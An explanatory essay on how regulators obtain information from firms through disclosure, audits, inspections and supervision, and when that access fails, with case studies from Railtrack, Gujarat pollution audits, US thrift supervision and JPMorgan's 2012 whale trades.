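# What regulators learn from disclosure and audit rights, and when access is not enough

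## What regulators can demand, and how seeing differs from controlling

Regulators of railways, banks, aircraft makers and, more recently, AI developers depend on those firms for much of what they know. Each firm knows things about its conduct or product that the regulator does not, which economists call an information asymmetry. Legislatures narrow this gap by granting access rights, which are legal or contractual rights to obtain information from a firm by report, request, audit, test or inspection. A control right is the power to make a firm act or stop, for example through an order, a permit, ownership or a limit on production. Most regulators have some of each, but the mix varies a good deal between industries.

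In 1999, two British regulators used different powers to deal with broken rails. Railtrack, which owned the national network of track, signals, bridges and stations, had 937 broken rails in 1998-99, up from 750 three years earlier. When breaks multiplied in the Severn Tunnel, the Health and Safety Executive, which regulated safety, ordered Railtrack to replace the track there and restrict train speeds until it had done so. The order was binding at once. In August, the Office of the Rail Regulator, which enforced Railtrack's licence and set its charges, told the company to reduce the number of broken rails across the network and asked for detailed information on the causes. This could lead to enforcement only if officials later concluded that Railtrack was in breach of its licence. Railtrack did not accept that it was, and pointed to heavier freight traffic. The National Audit Office, which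 audits public spending for Parliament, covers both episodes in *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* (2000).

### The tools, from published plans to resident inspectors

A regulator's means of obtaining information are roughly stronger the less the firm decides what the regulator sees. Disclosure is at the weak end, because the firm prepares the information that it publishes or gives to the regulator. The Rail Regulator, for instance, required Railtrack to publish its plans for maintaining and renewing the network. Customers and rivals can read a published plan and may spot what officials miss, but the firm writes it with those readers in mind. Regular private reports don't have that audience. Large American banks send the Federal Reserve daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on their business lines and internal risk controls. But a firm that knows the form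 in advance can arrange its affairs to look good on it.

In an information request, the regulator chooses the question, as the Rail Regulator did over broken rails, but the firm writes the answer. An audit is an examination of a firm's claims or systems against a standard by someone other than the people who run them. Britain's water companies had to employ independent "reporters", whom the water regulator approved, to verify the figures they submitted and give a professional opinion on them. The company pays for this kind of audit, which saves taxpayers money but gives the auditor a reason to please the company.

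British financial regulation has a stronger version. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require a review of a firm by an outside expert, or "skilled person". The FCA sets the scope and the firm pays. FCA figures for 2025/26 show 31 new reviews, twelve of them on financial crime. The 19 reviews that finished that year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. The firm usually appoints the expert. It did so in 26 of the 31 new reviews, and the FCA's *Skilled person reviews* shows the same for all eight that began between April and June 2026. The FCA must approve the firm's choice, which makes it harder, but not impossible, for the firm to pick a friendly reviewer.

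Firms cannot control the timing of surprise inspections. The US Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 requires at least four full inspections of every underground mine each year and forbids advance notice of them. The strongest tool is an inspector stationed permanently on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors with offices at the power plants, where they see routine operation as well as the days when everyone is on their best behaviour. American bank examiners have worked in a similar way inside the largest banks, whereas British bank supervisors mostly stay in their own offices, because they can get nearly everything they need from documents and conversations.

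Officials often combine several of these tools in what lawyers call supervision, a form of continuing oversight in which they can request non-public information and use discretion in deciding what to request and how to respond. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a law article from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that supervision is justified only where no other approach would achieve the aim, because it gives officials real power with sometimes limited accountability. It argues that supervising the leading AI companies meets this test.

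Firms claim much of what they give regulators as confidential business information, meaning material they want kept from the public because rivals could profit from it, such as a design or a customer list. The regulator may still read the whole file, but everyone else gets a redacted copy or nothing. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from release, and since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a firm that wants this protection no longer has to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. The arrangement makes sense because firms answer more freely when they trust the agency to keep their information private, but it also prevents anyone outside the agency from checking a firm's account or noticing that officials have had the evidence for months without acting on it.

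### Five conditions, and a railway without a register

Access can change an outcome only if five conditions hold. The information must exist, it must reach the regulator, it must be true and complete, and someone there must understand it. The regulator must also have a control right that fits the problem and be prepared to use it. The stronger tools mostly help information arrive and help officials catch what is false or missing. They help much less if the firm never made a record, although an inspector with the right instruments can sometimes make one.

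Railtrack, which owned Britain's rail network, had not compiled a full record of its assets. In October 2000 a train derailed on a broken rail at Hatfield, north of London, killing four people and injuring 70. Railtrack then reviewed the condition of the whole network, slowed trains over wide areas and renewed large amounts of track. The government and both regulators thought this response understandable but possibly too cautious, and the National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004) attributes it partly to the company's poor knowledge of its own assets. The average share of trains running on time fell from 88 per cent before the accident to 77 per cent afterwards. A year after the crash the High Court put Railtrack into administration, an insolvency procedure.

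Railtrack had never set up a register of the condition of its assets. Many engineers from British Rail, the state operator, had gone to the contractors who took over maintenance at privatisation. Railtrack paid those contractors fixed prices under "closed book" terms, so it had no clear idea what work it was getting for the money. Railtrack and the contractors each held some local records, but the company had no effective way of combining them into a national picture. By the time it collapsed, it did not know what needed repair, what the repairs would cost or what risks it was running.

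The Rail Regulator knew little more about the state of the network than Railtrack did. Six months before Hatfield, the National Audit Office reported that officials lacked a comprehensive picture of how well Railtrack was looking after many of its assets, and that they had not required independent checks on all the key figures it sent them. Officials watched spending instead, because they could count it. The 1996 privatisation prospectus had projected £10.5 billion for maintenance and renewal between 1995 and 2001, and officials worried at first that Railtrack was falling behind. By 2000 it expected to overspend by about £750 million, but that did not show that the money was going to the right places. Railtrack's contracts with the train operators also rewarded it for cutting delays. It earned bonuses every year from 1996-97 to 1998-99, including £25 million in the last year, while the number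 of broken rails rose by a quarter. Railtrack thought the regulator should concentrate on performance measures such as delays. The auditors answered that signals, bridges and stations can deteriorate a long way before any train runs late.

Track was the one asset on which the regulator had reasonably full information. Officials knew that the share in satisfactory or better condition had fallen from 90 per cent in 1994 to 87 per cent in 1996 and recovered to 89 per cent by 1998, but a national percentage could not show them which rails were cracked. The likely cause at Hatfield was rolling contact fatigue, in which repeated heavy loads make small cracks grow until the rail fails. Engineering X, a safety programme of the Royal Academy of Engineering, notes that British Rail's researchers had studied it in the 1970s, and that a letter of December 1999 warned that Railtrack's own specification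 did not guard against it sufficiently. Despite this general knowledge, Railtrack lacked a usable account of where on the network the fatigue had developed.

Finding out the condition of the assets took years and a great deal of money. In May 2001 Railtrack announced that it was £3.6 billion short of the income it would need for the five years to 2006. Its technical director estimated that about £2 billion of this came directly from knowing the assets better since Hatfield, Railway Gazette reported. The Rail Regulator had already amended Railtrack's licence to require it, from 18 April 2001, to keep a register of the condition, capacity and capability of its assets, as a minister confirmed in Parliament (Hansard, 2001). Railtrack's successor expected to largely meet the aims of that licence requirement by autumn 2005, five years after the crash, according to a later answer (Hansard, 2004).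 The regulator also borrowed the idea of an independent reporter from the water industry, and the consultancy AMCL, in that role, audited the successor's asset information several times.

### Formal and real authority

A regulator with every legal power it could want may still end up approving whatever the firm proposes, even if the relevant information exists. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to pass to whoever has the information.

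In their model a principal (a board of directors, for example) and an agent (the management) must choose one project from several that look alike until somebody investigates. For each party at least one of the projects would be very bad, so nobody wants to pick blind. The principal discovers what the projects are worth with probability E and the agent does so with probability e, and each can improve the odds by spending effort. If the principal finds out, she picks her favourite, worth B to her. If only the agent finds out, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between zero and one and measures how far their interests agree. She accepts the recommendation, because any alternative she picked for herself would be a guess. Before the cost of her own effort, she can therefore expect

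E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

If B is 100, α is 0.6, E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the principal expects 20 + 43.2 = 63.2. The agent in effect makes the decision in 72 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.9), although the principal could overrule him every time. An agency with three engineers and a thousand-page safety file is in much the same position as the principal.

The principal can learn more, which helps up to a point. If E rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes, she expects 77. But the agent benefits from his own research only when the principal has failed to find out, so he puts in less effort as E rises. If e drops to 0.6 as a result, she expects 68, before subtracting anything for her own extra effort. Aghion and Tirole add that real authority shifts towards the agent when the principal has too many matters to look into any of them properly, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors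 must all agree before anyone intervenes. They also show that an agent whose aims differ sharply from the principal's may tell her less when she has the power to decide, because he fears how she would use the information.

They wrote about organisations, where a boss who lacks information accepts an agent's advice because the agent's favourite project is, on average, good for her too. If a firm's favourite project is on average bad for the public, a regulator who lacks information does better to refuse it, but whether the regulator can do so depends on the law. If the firm needs a permit, officials who do not understand its application can turn it down until the firm explains itself, but if the firm may go ahead unless somebody stops it, it benefits from their lack of understanding.

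### When hiding pays

A firm that expects a regulator to act on bad news has a reason to keep the news to itself. In the simplest case, which follows the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, the decision comes down to one comparison. Let G be what the firm gains by hiding something, p the chance that the regulator detects it, and F the fine. Hiding pays if

G > p × F.

Suppose a firm would save $10 million by not reporting a defect, and the regulator would find out one time in five. If the fine is F, the expected fine is 0.2 × F, so F has to exceed $50 million before reporting is cheaper. If better access rights double the chance of detection to 0.4, a fine above $25 million is enough. Inspections and penalties can therefore substitute for each other, but only while the fine is larger than the gain. If the law caps fines at $1 million, a firm that is certain to be caught still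 comes out $9 million ahead, so more audits or resident inspectors would not make reporting cheaper.

Most firms also risk losing customers or a licence if a defect is discovered, and those losses should be added to the fine. If discovery would drive away $60 million of business, the expected loss at one chance in five is 0.2 × $61 million, or $12.2 million, and the firm does better to report even with the fine capped at $1 million. But the decision may fall to a manager who has reason not to report, because their bonus depends on this year's results and they will have left before anyone finds out.

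The Rail Regulator avoided a fixed cap by making its penalty grow with the failure. Railtrack was to pay £4 million for every percentage point by which it missed its target for reducing delays in 1999-2000. In March 2000 Railtrack expected a reduction of 10 per cent against the required 12.7, which would have meant a fine of nearly £11 million for a company with an income of about £2.6 billion a year. Railtrack challenged the size of the penalty in court. A sliding penalty works only if somebody measures the failure, and nobody had a comparable measure for the state of the bridges.

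The comparison between G and p × F does not cover Railtrack's worst failing, because the company could not conceal a register that it did not have. Heavy penalties for concealment might even do some harm in such a case, if managers conclude that they need not report what they never measure. A duty to keep the record, like the licence condition of 2001, removes that option.

### Whether an owner sees more than a regulator

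Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether a government would see more of what a firm hides from regulators if it bought the firm. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) define ownership by control. No contract can list in advance everything that might be done with a machine, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves out, a power they call the residual rights of control. In their example, a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies from a printer and then wants more, and the owner of the press decides whether to run it again. On this account, ownership reveals nothing by itself, because Grossman and Hart assume that any audit a parent company can make of its subsidiary would be equally feasible if the two were separate firms. On that assumption, a government that wanted to read a railway's books could write that right into a licence instead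 of buying the railway.

They allow one exception, in a footnote. Sometimes nobody can specify audit rights in advance, and then what a party can see depends on what it owns. Carl Shapiro and Robert Willig in 1990, and Klaus Schmidt independently in the same year, treated this as the normal case. In *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization*, Schmidt (1995) writes that an owner has privileged access to the firm's accounting system and can shape what outsiders see there by setting the prices at which one division sells to another or by choosing among depreciation methods. His example is British Telecom, since the British government presumably found it harder to get detailed information about the company after selling it.

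From there, Schmidt (1996) concludes in *The Costs and Benefits of Privatization* that a government may be better off not knowing a firm's costs. Suppose that a service costs either 60 or 100 to provide, and that a manager who works hard at cutting waste raises the chance of the lower cost from 0.3 to 0.5. A government that owns the firm sees the true cost and covers it, so a manager on a fixed wage gains nothing from the hard work. A government that has sold the firm cannot see the true cost. If it wants the service in either case, it must offer 100, and an owner whose costs are 60 keeps the other 40. The hard work is therefore worth 8 to the owner (0.2 × 40), who will do it if they value the effort at less than that. The government overpays when costs are low, and to limit the overpayment it buys less than would be efficient when costs are high. Schmidt treats the sale as a way to make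 a threat credible, because a government that cannot see the costs will really cut subsidies when the firm says they are high. Shapiro and Willig preferred ignorance for a different reason, which is that a regulator with a private agenda can pursue it less the less he knows about the firm.

All of this assumes that owners know more, which some economists have questioned. Aghion and Tirole remark that Schmidt and others posit the link between ownership and information without formally establishing it. Laffont (1994), in *Comment on "Public Versus Regulated Private Enterprise," by Willig*, calls the assumption debatable "despite its commonsense flavor". A state-owned firm still has a manager who is closer to the facts than any minister and has his own aims. Laffont reports that the French Finance Ministry claimed to know less about certain firms after the state nationalised them. As private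 companies, they had to give the ministry information to justify their subsidies. After nationalisation, their politically connected directors could bypass the ministry and go to the president. Private firms on the stock market also have a share price, which provides information. Laffont wanted more evidence before anyone relied on the assumption. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, do not use it. In their analysis, a private prison differs from a public one because the contractor can hire cheaper guards without asking the government first.

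The history of Britain's railway after Railtrack gives a little support to each side. The government set up Network Rail, a company without shareholders, to take over the network. Network Rail based its bid largely on Railtrack's figures and allowed for running costs of around £4 billion a year. Within months of taking over in October 2002, it had raised the forecast to more than £6 billion, so it seems to have learned something from inside the company that it had not learned as a bidder. On the other hand, a licence condition had imposed the duty to build an asset register eighteen months before the network changed hands, and Network Rail started out knowing as little as Railtrack had.

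Grossman and Hart's footnote is probably the best guide to when ownership improves access to information. If a legislature can specify in advance what officials will need to look at, a regulator can see the books as an owner would without owning the firm. If it cannot, a supervisor's discretion to request things that no statute lists provides some of the same access, and ownership adds rather little, particularly if the minister in charge is as busy as Aghion and Tirole's principal. Ownership matters more for control. An owner who dislikes what the books show can order a change that afternoon, while a supervisor has to find a power that covers the case and be ready to defend its use in court.

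## Experiments that measure what audits and inspections achieve

Ordinary records are a poor guide to how much it matters that a firm pays its own auditor, or that officials rarely visit a bank, because regulators look hardest at firms they already suspect. The most heavily inspected factories may be the dirtiest only because regulators inspect dirty factories more often. Researchers can learn more when chance, or something close to it, determines which firms are scrutinized. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat let economists assign auditors and inspections by lottery in two overlapping experiments. In the United States, an office that supervised savings banks moved to another city in 1983 and lost nearly all its supervisors, for reasons unrelated to the banks.

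### Who pays the auditor

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought inspections were failing, required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and sends its report to the plant and the Board. The plant chooses and pays the firm. As safeguards, the court required the Board to recertify audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and provided that an auditor who files false reports can lose its certificate.

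Few of the people involved believed the audit reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements. Board officials only skimmed the reports because they thought them useless for enforcement. Industry then sued to end the audit requirement, arguing that the Board never followed up on the audits, and lost.

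The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 the researchers picked 233 at random for a new system and kept the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers chose at random, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to check a random fifth of the readings, usually about ten days later, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

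Towards the end of the second year the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, without having told the auditors that this might happen. For suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The auditors had put 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the colleges found only 19 per cent. A figure slightly below the limit would let a plant pass without attracting attention. Auditors reported such figures even for some plants that were much cleaner, probably because making up a number cost less than taking a measurement.

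Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Better auditors do not seem to explain the change, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at plants assigned to them by lottery than at plants that had hired them. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just inside the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the colleges' checks.

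Pollution was also lower at the plants with assigned auditors. In a survey about six months after the last audits, the average difference was 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Nearly all of the improvement was in water. But the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, shows how pollution could fall without many more readings meeting the limit. At plants whose waste water got no further treatment elsewhere, the colleges found an average of 191 milligrams per litre against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would lower that average by about 43 milligrams per litre, to nearly five times the limit.

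The plants that cleaned up appear to have been those facing the harshest penalties. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the electricity made up fewer than one in ten of the Board's responses to readings less than one and a half times the limit, but more than seven in ten of its responses to readings above ten times the limit. The pollution cuts came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of plants. Honest audits made detection more likely for every plant, but only extreme polluters faced an expected penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from hiding their pollution.

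Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package because they had too few plants to try each one separately. They think some parts would fail alone. For example, if auditors were paid more but not re-checked, they would probably keep the extra money or return it to the client. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, but this is weaker evidence than the random assignment provides because there was no comparison group for the bonus alone. The fall in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings shrinks it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine. The experiment lasted only two years, and with more time plants might find a way to corrupt the people who do the re-checks.

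Even so, the reform's benefits seem to exceed its cost. By a tentative calculation, it costs about $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, although the second figure depends on strong assumptions about how much harm the pollution does.

The old Gujarat system is uncomfortably similar to respected arrangements elsewhere, including Britain's skilled person reviews, although the Financial Conduct Authority has far fewer reviewers to watch. Gujarat certified and rotated its auditors and could disqualify them, but they still wrote what their clients wanted.

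### What happens after an inspector finds a violation

The Board could also send its own inspectors, whom the plants did not pay. To study these inspections, the same team persuaded the Board to double its inspection rate at half of a sample of 960 plants. The sample included the 473 plants from the audit experiment. In 2008 the Board had inspected the 960 plants an average of about 1.2 times each, and around 40 per cent of them had received fewer visits than the rules prescribed. The researchers required the Board to choose plants for the extra visits at random, so that officials could not direct the visits to particular plants.

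*Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a final survey in which about 60 per cent of readings at ordinary plants were within the pollution limit. Extra inspections raised this share by about 2.5 percentage points and lowered average pollution by less than 0.02 standard deviations, but neither change is distinguishable from zero. Letters reminding some plants of their legal obligations also had no significant effect.

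Part of the explanation is that the Board was already choosing its targets reasonably well. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits therefore went mostly to plants that officials had been leaving alone, and they found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. Since the Board kept its harshest penalties for extreme violators, most of what the extra inspectors found was unlikely to lead to a severe penalty.

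The researchers estimated the value of discretion using a model in which the Board and a plant take turns. The Board can inspect, warn, punish or drop the matter, and the plant can install equipment or ignore the Board. In simulations, inspections that officials target reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model as well as the lottery, because no experiment let officials choose where the extra inspections went. The researchers still judged the Board's information about pollution to be poor and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

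It could take months for an inspection to lead to a cleaner plant. In one case from the Board's files, an inspector visited in September 2008, and the Board ordered the plant to close the following January. Sixteen days later the plant installed pollution-control equipment. Inspectors returned twice within a week and evidently thought the equipment inadequate, and in May the Board ordered closure again. The plant then changed its production process, and the Board lifted the order in late June, more than nine months after the first visit. The Board pursued this case, but in about 83 per cent of the rounds in which it could have taken a further step, it took none for 60 days, which the researchers count as letting the matter drop. A reading more than five times the limit lowered that share by only 12 to 18 percentage points.

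The Board officials who decided on penalties did not know whether a report came from a plant in the experiment, and statistical tests showed no sign that they treated the two groups differently. So the extra inspections probably did not fail because officials ignored the reports.

Pollution did fall in the audit experiment, which took place in the same state at the same time and under the same penalties. One possible reason for the difference is that inspections did not always produce a measurement. In 2008 the Board collected a pollution reading from only about four in ten of the plants, whereas an auditor was supposed to take a full set on each of three visits a year. The plants that had to submit audits were also the heavier polluters. But the margins of error on the two pollution estimates overlap, so the difference may also be smaller than it looks.

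The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, assigns some of its inspections at random. According to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, these inspections led on average to 9 per cent fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the next five years. The study also estimated that OSHA could avert 66 per cent more injuries at the sites it inspects, without spending more, if it used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries.

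### What a region lost with its supervisors

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, are American lenders that mostly financed house purchases. In 1980 they held about a quarter of the assets of all US deposit-taking institutions. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks, under a board in Washington, lent to thrifts and oversaw them. The board employed examiners, who had access to thrifts' books and checked them for technical breaches of the rules, but could not question the value of a loan or ask a thrift to correct anything. The regional banks employed supervisors, who had more control. They could visit a thrift, judge its loans and managers, and press its directors to fix problems. Only the board could formally order a thrift to stop a practice, but it much preferred the regional banks to get an agreement.

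The regional bank that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas was in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texans had wanted it in Dallas since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress prevented the move until their influence weakened. The board in Washington approved it in 1983, and the bank moved within months. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that the relocation packages were meagre and that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Only two of the eleven who stayed worked in the field. They split the region and its almost 500 thrifts between them, at a time when thrifts were still learning to use new powers to make riskier loans. Later in the decade, a normal load was three thrifts per supervisor. Fewer examiners left, but the disruption also reduced the number of examinations,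 which did not recover until 1986.

Manela (2018) pointed out in a discussion of *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* that supervisors may spend more time on risky banks, and that a bad economy can increase risk and reduce supervision at once, so a simple comparison of supervision and risk proves little. The move was close to an ideal natural experiment because the change in supervision came from a quarrel between two states over an office. Kandrac and Schlusche concentrated on thrifts with federal charters, about 170 of them in the region, because those elsewhere in the country faced the same capital requirements and the same limits on what they could own. Any difference that appeared after the move was therefore unlikely to come from the rules.

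The unsupervised thrifts increased their risky property investments by about 7 percentage points of total assets relative to the others. They also grew faster and used accounting devices to make their capital look larger. A 7-point increase is large for a lender with little capital. If a thrift with $100 million of assets and $2 million of capital put an extra $7 million into risky property and lost 30 per cent of it, the $2.1 million loss would exceed its capital.

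The researchers did not find the same pattern at commercial banks in the same states, which lent in the same economy but answered to a different supervisor. This makes a regional cause, such as a property boom in Texas, less likely. The additional risk-taking also stopped after supervision was reinforced, according to an early version of the study by Kandrac and Schlusche (2017). In 1986 Washington had sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other regions for six weeks of intensive examinations, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*.

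By then the thrifts had already made many of the loans. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, in the version Kandrac and Schlusche published in 2021, reports that the lapse in oversight made thrifts more likely to fail and made the failures more expensive. Some of the expense came from bad loans that buyers of failed thrifts would not take, which stayed with the deposit insurance fund. The rest came from delay, because with so few supervisors, insolvent thrifts stayed open longer and kept losing money.

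The study cannot separate the effect of losing information from the effect of losing pressure, because examinations became rarer in the same months that the supervisors disappeared. Pressure seems to have mattered a good deal, since examiners could do little about bad loans that broke no technical rule. The new property lending was mostly legal, so only a supervisor could object to it as unwise.

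### Beyond Gujarat and Dallas

Gujarat's Board was short of reliable information, and its environmental audits were unusually bad, so an 80 per cent fall in false reports can't be expected wherever a regulator takes over the hiring of auditors. But the conflict of interest also exists outside India. Duflo and colleagues cite work on American credit-rating agencies, which companies pay to assess their own debt. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with the business. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by debt issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

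The Gujarat remedy is harder to apply elsewhere than the diagnosis. It worked partly because a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later and compare readings. Many audits can't be re-checked this way. Two competent accountants can value the same loan differently, and an evaluator whom an AI company has chosen to test its model may have to invent the test. A bonus for matching the re-check would make little sense if the re-check is itself a matter of opinion. A financial auditor also needs time to learn a client's books, so drawing a new auditor by lot each year would waste much of that knowledge, and the economists suggest longer assignments in such cases. Central payment and assignment do not depend on an exact measurement, but nobody has shown that they would be enough without one.

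The savings-bank result seems to me to need a different caution, because it comes from an extreme case.

Two field agents for almost 500 thrifts is close to no supervision, so the damage that followed is weak evidence about whether a large bank with forty examiners would behave better with fifty. Thrifts had also just gained the power to make riskier loans, so there was more for supervisors to miss than in a quieter period.

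Research on ordinary variations in supervision is closer to that question, and Kandrac and Schlusche summarise some of it. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that banks with a lenient supervisor put off correcting problems until a stricter one arrived. Hirtle and colleagues (2016) compared the largest banks in a region with those ranked just below them, which get noticeably fewer hours of supervision. The banks with more supervision had fewer overdue loans but similar reserves against losses.

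## JPMorgan Chase in 2012: examiners on site and reports that stopped

JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, was supervised far more closely than the thrifts of 1983. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, had about 65 examiners and related staff working in the bank's buildings. They conducted about 60 examinations a year, each lasting three to six weeks, and monitored the bank's internal reports in between. Even so, one unit lost more than $6 billion that year on a position whose size the OCC learned from the press.

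The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Its investigators collected nearly 90,000 documents, including confidential OCC files, and reviewed more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. Four former London employees at the centre of the trading refused interviews, so the report's account of their side comes from their emails and calls and from summaries of interviews the bank conducted.

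### The unit and its position

The Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out, mostly in safe securities. In 2006 the bank also let it trade credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. A trader who buys protection makes regular payments to the seller and gains at the seller's expense if the companies default. The bank called these holdings the Synthetic Credit Portfolio and described them as a hedge against losses on its other lending and investments.

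The portfolio's net size, measured by the amount of debt its contracts referred to, grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end. The bank then told the unit to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital a bank must hold. Banks usually do this by selling risky positions, but the traders instead sold protection to offset the protection they had already bought. By the end of March 2012 the portfolio had reached $157 billion. It was now a net seller of protection, so it would lose money in the kind of crisis it was supposed to insure against. The unit lost about $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March. Total losses reached $2.1 billion by the end of April and at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

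For years the OCC knew almost nothing about the portfolio. The bank did not normally send it the internal approvals for new kinds of trading, and the OCC said that seeing the approval for this trading would have let it monitor the trading but not forbid it. The unit also renamed and regrouped its portfolios several times, and none of the portfolio lists it gave the OCC between 2007 and 2012 named this one. Ina Drew, who ran the unit, said it made the changes for business reasons.

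In 2010, the OCC examined the unit and required it to document its investment decisions. The requirement covered two groups of investments, and the derivatives were in the smaller one. Examiners recalled that Drew argued with them for 45 minutes and accused them of trying to destroy the bank's business, while Drew remembered a good two-way discussion. Her written reply promised better records for the larger group but did not mention the smaller one. She later called the omission unintentional, and nobody at the OCC noticed it at the time. The agency should have checked the bank's progress by December 2011, but it postponed the check to the autumn of 2012. The OCC had therefore already made a binding demand for much of the information it later lacked, but did not enforce it.

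### What the bank stopped sending

Examiners relied heavily on the bank's standard internal reports. One was a monthly management report from the treasury, with a section on the Chief Investment Office. It became thinner over time, and the OCC complained to the bank's chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein. In January 2012 the section disappeared. The unit had started to issue its own monthly report without telling the OCC. The OCC received no copy until it asked for one in April, when the bank supplied it promptly.

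The OCC also received a monthly valuation report, in which a control group checked the prices the unit put on its assets. The February and March reports did not arrive, and the OCC did not notice until after the press stories. It asked for them on 13 April and received them the same day. The monthly profit-and-loss report kept coming, but it did not show the derivatives separately, so an examiner could not tell from it that the derivatives were losing money.

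The bank produced the missing reports so quickly that a single email in March would probably have been enough to get them. It is less clear how much the OCC would have learned from them. By then the traders had stopped valuing their contracts at the midpoint of the market range and were using more flattering prices. By the end of March the difference came to $512 million. The control group's reports had not stopped this practice. The bank later raised the reserve in the March report roughly fivefold, but did not send the OCC the new version until 17 May.

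In late January or early February, the OCC also stopped receiving the daily profit-and-loss figures of the Investment Bank, a different and larger division. Examiners first assumed that the email system had failed. According to the OCC, the bank then explained that its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had ordered the halt because he thought the figures gave the agency too much information. The bank added that it wanted to limit circulation because somebody had been leaking its data, although the OCC was not responsible for the leaks. Braunstein agreed to restart the reports, and the OCC said that Dimon raised his voice at him when this came up at a meeting. The interruption lasted less than a week.

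This halt did not hide the derivatives losses, which were in another part of the bank. But it is good evidence that the bank's most senior executive thought he could decide what the examiners needed. It also shows that the OCC could get a report resumed within days when somebody was waiting for it, though nobody seems to have been waiting for the reports on the Chief Investment Office.

The bank also gave the OCC a misleading picture in person. At a quarterly meeting at the end of January, the unit's chief financial officer, John Wilmot, told examiners that its trading book was shrinking and that its risk-weighted assets would fall from $70 billion to $40 billion. The examiners understood him to mean that the unit would hold fewer positions. Wilmot later said he had been speaking only of risk-weighted assets and did not know how the traders planned to reduce them. A few days earlier, the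 traders had proposed doing so by adding positions. The head trader had told managers that the portfolio had lost $100 million and might lose another $300 million, but Wilmot mentioned neither figure. He told Senate investigators that he did not review the portfolio's daily results.

### What the OCC had and did not use

The bank disclosed much more about its risk limits, the ceilings it set on its own traders. The Chief Investment Office had five kinds of limit, and the portfolio broke all of them in the first quarter of 2012. Between January and April the unit recorded more than 330 breaches. The bank reported them to the OCC as they happened, in routine emails with spreadsheets attached, and the OCC stored the reports in a central database. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no evidence that, before the press stories, anyone at the OCC analysed the breaches or asked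 what was causing them.

The pattern began in the first half of 2011, when the unit exceeded its stress limit eight times. The limit capped how much the unit could lose in a hypothetical crisis. One breach lasted seven weeks and reached 50 per cent above the cap. The reports attributed all the breaches to the unit's synthetic credit book. When the OCC asked for an explanation, the bank gave no details and the agency did not pursue the matter. Later that year, the unit made about $400 million from a bet that paid out when American Airlines went bankrupt. The OCC learned of the gain but did not ask where it came from. It should at least have asked, because the gain was large for a supposed insurance policy and the bank had no loans to the airline for the bet to protect.

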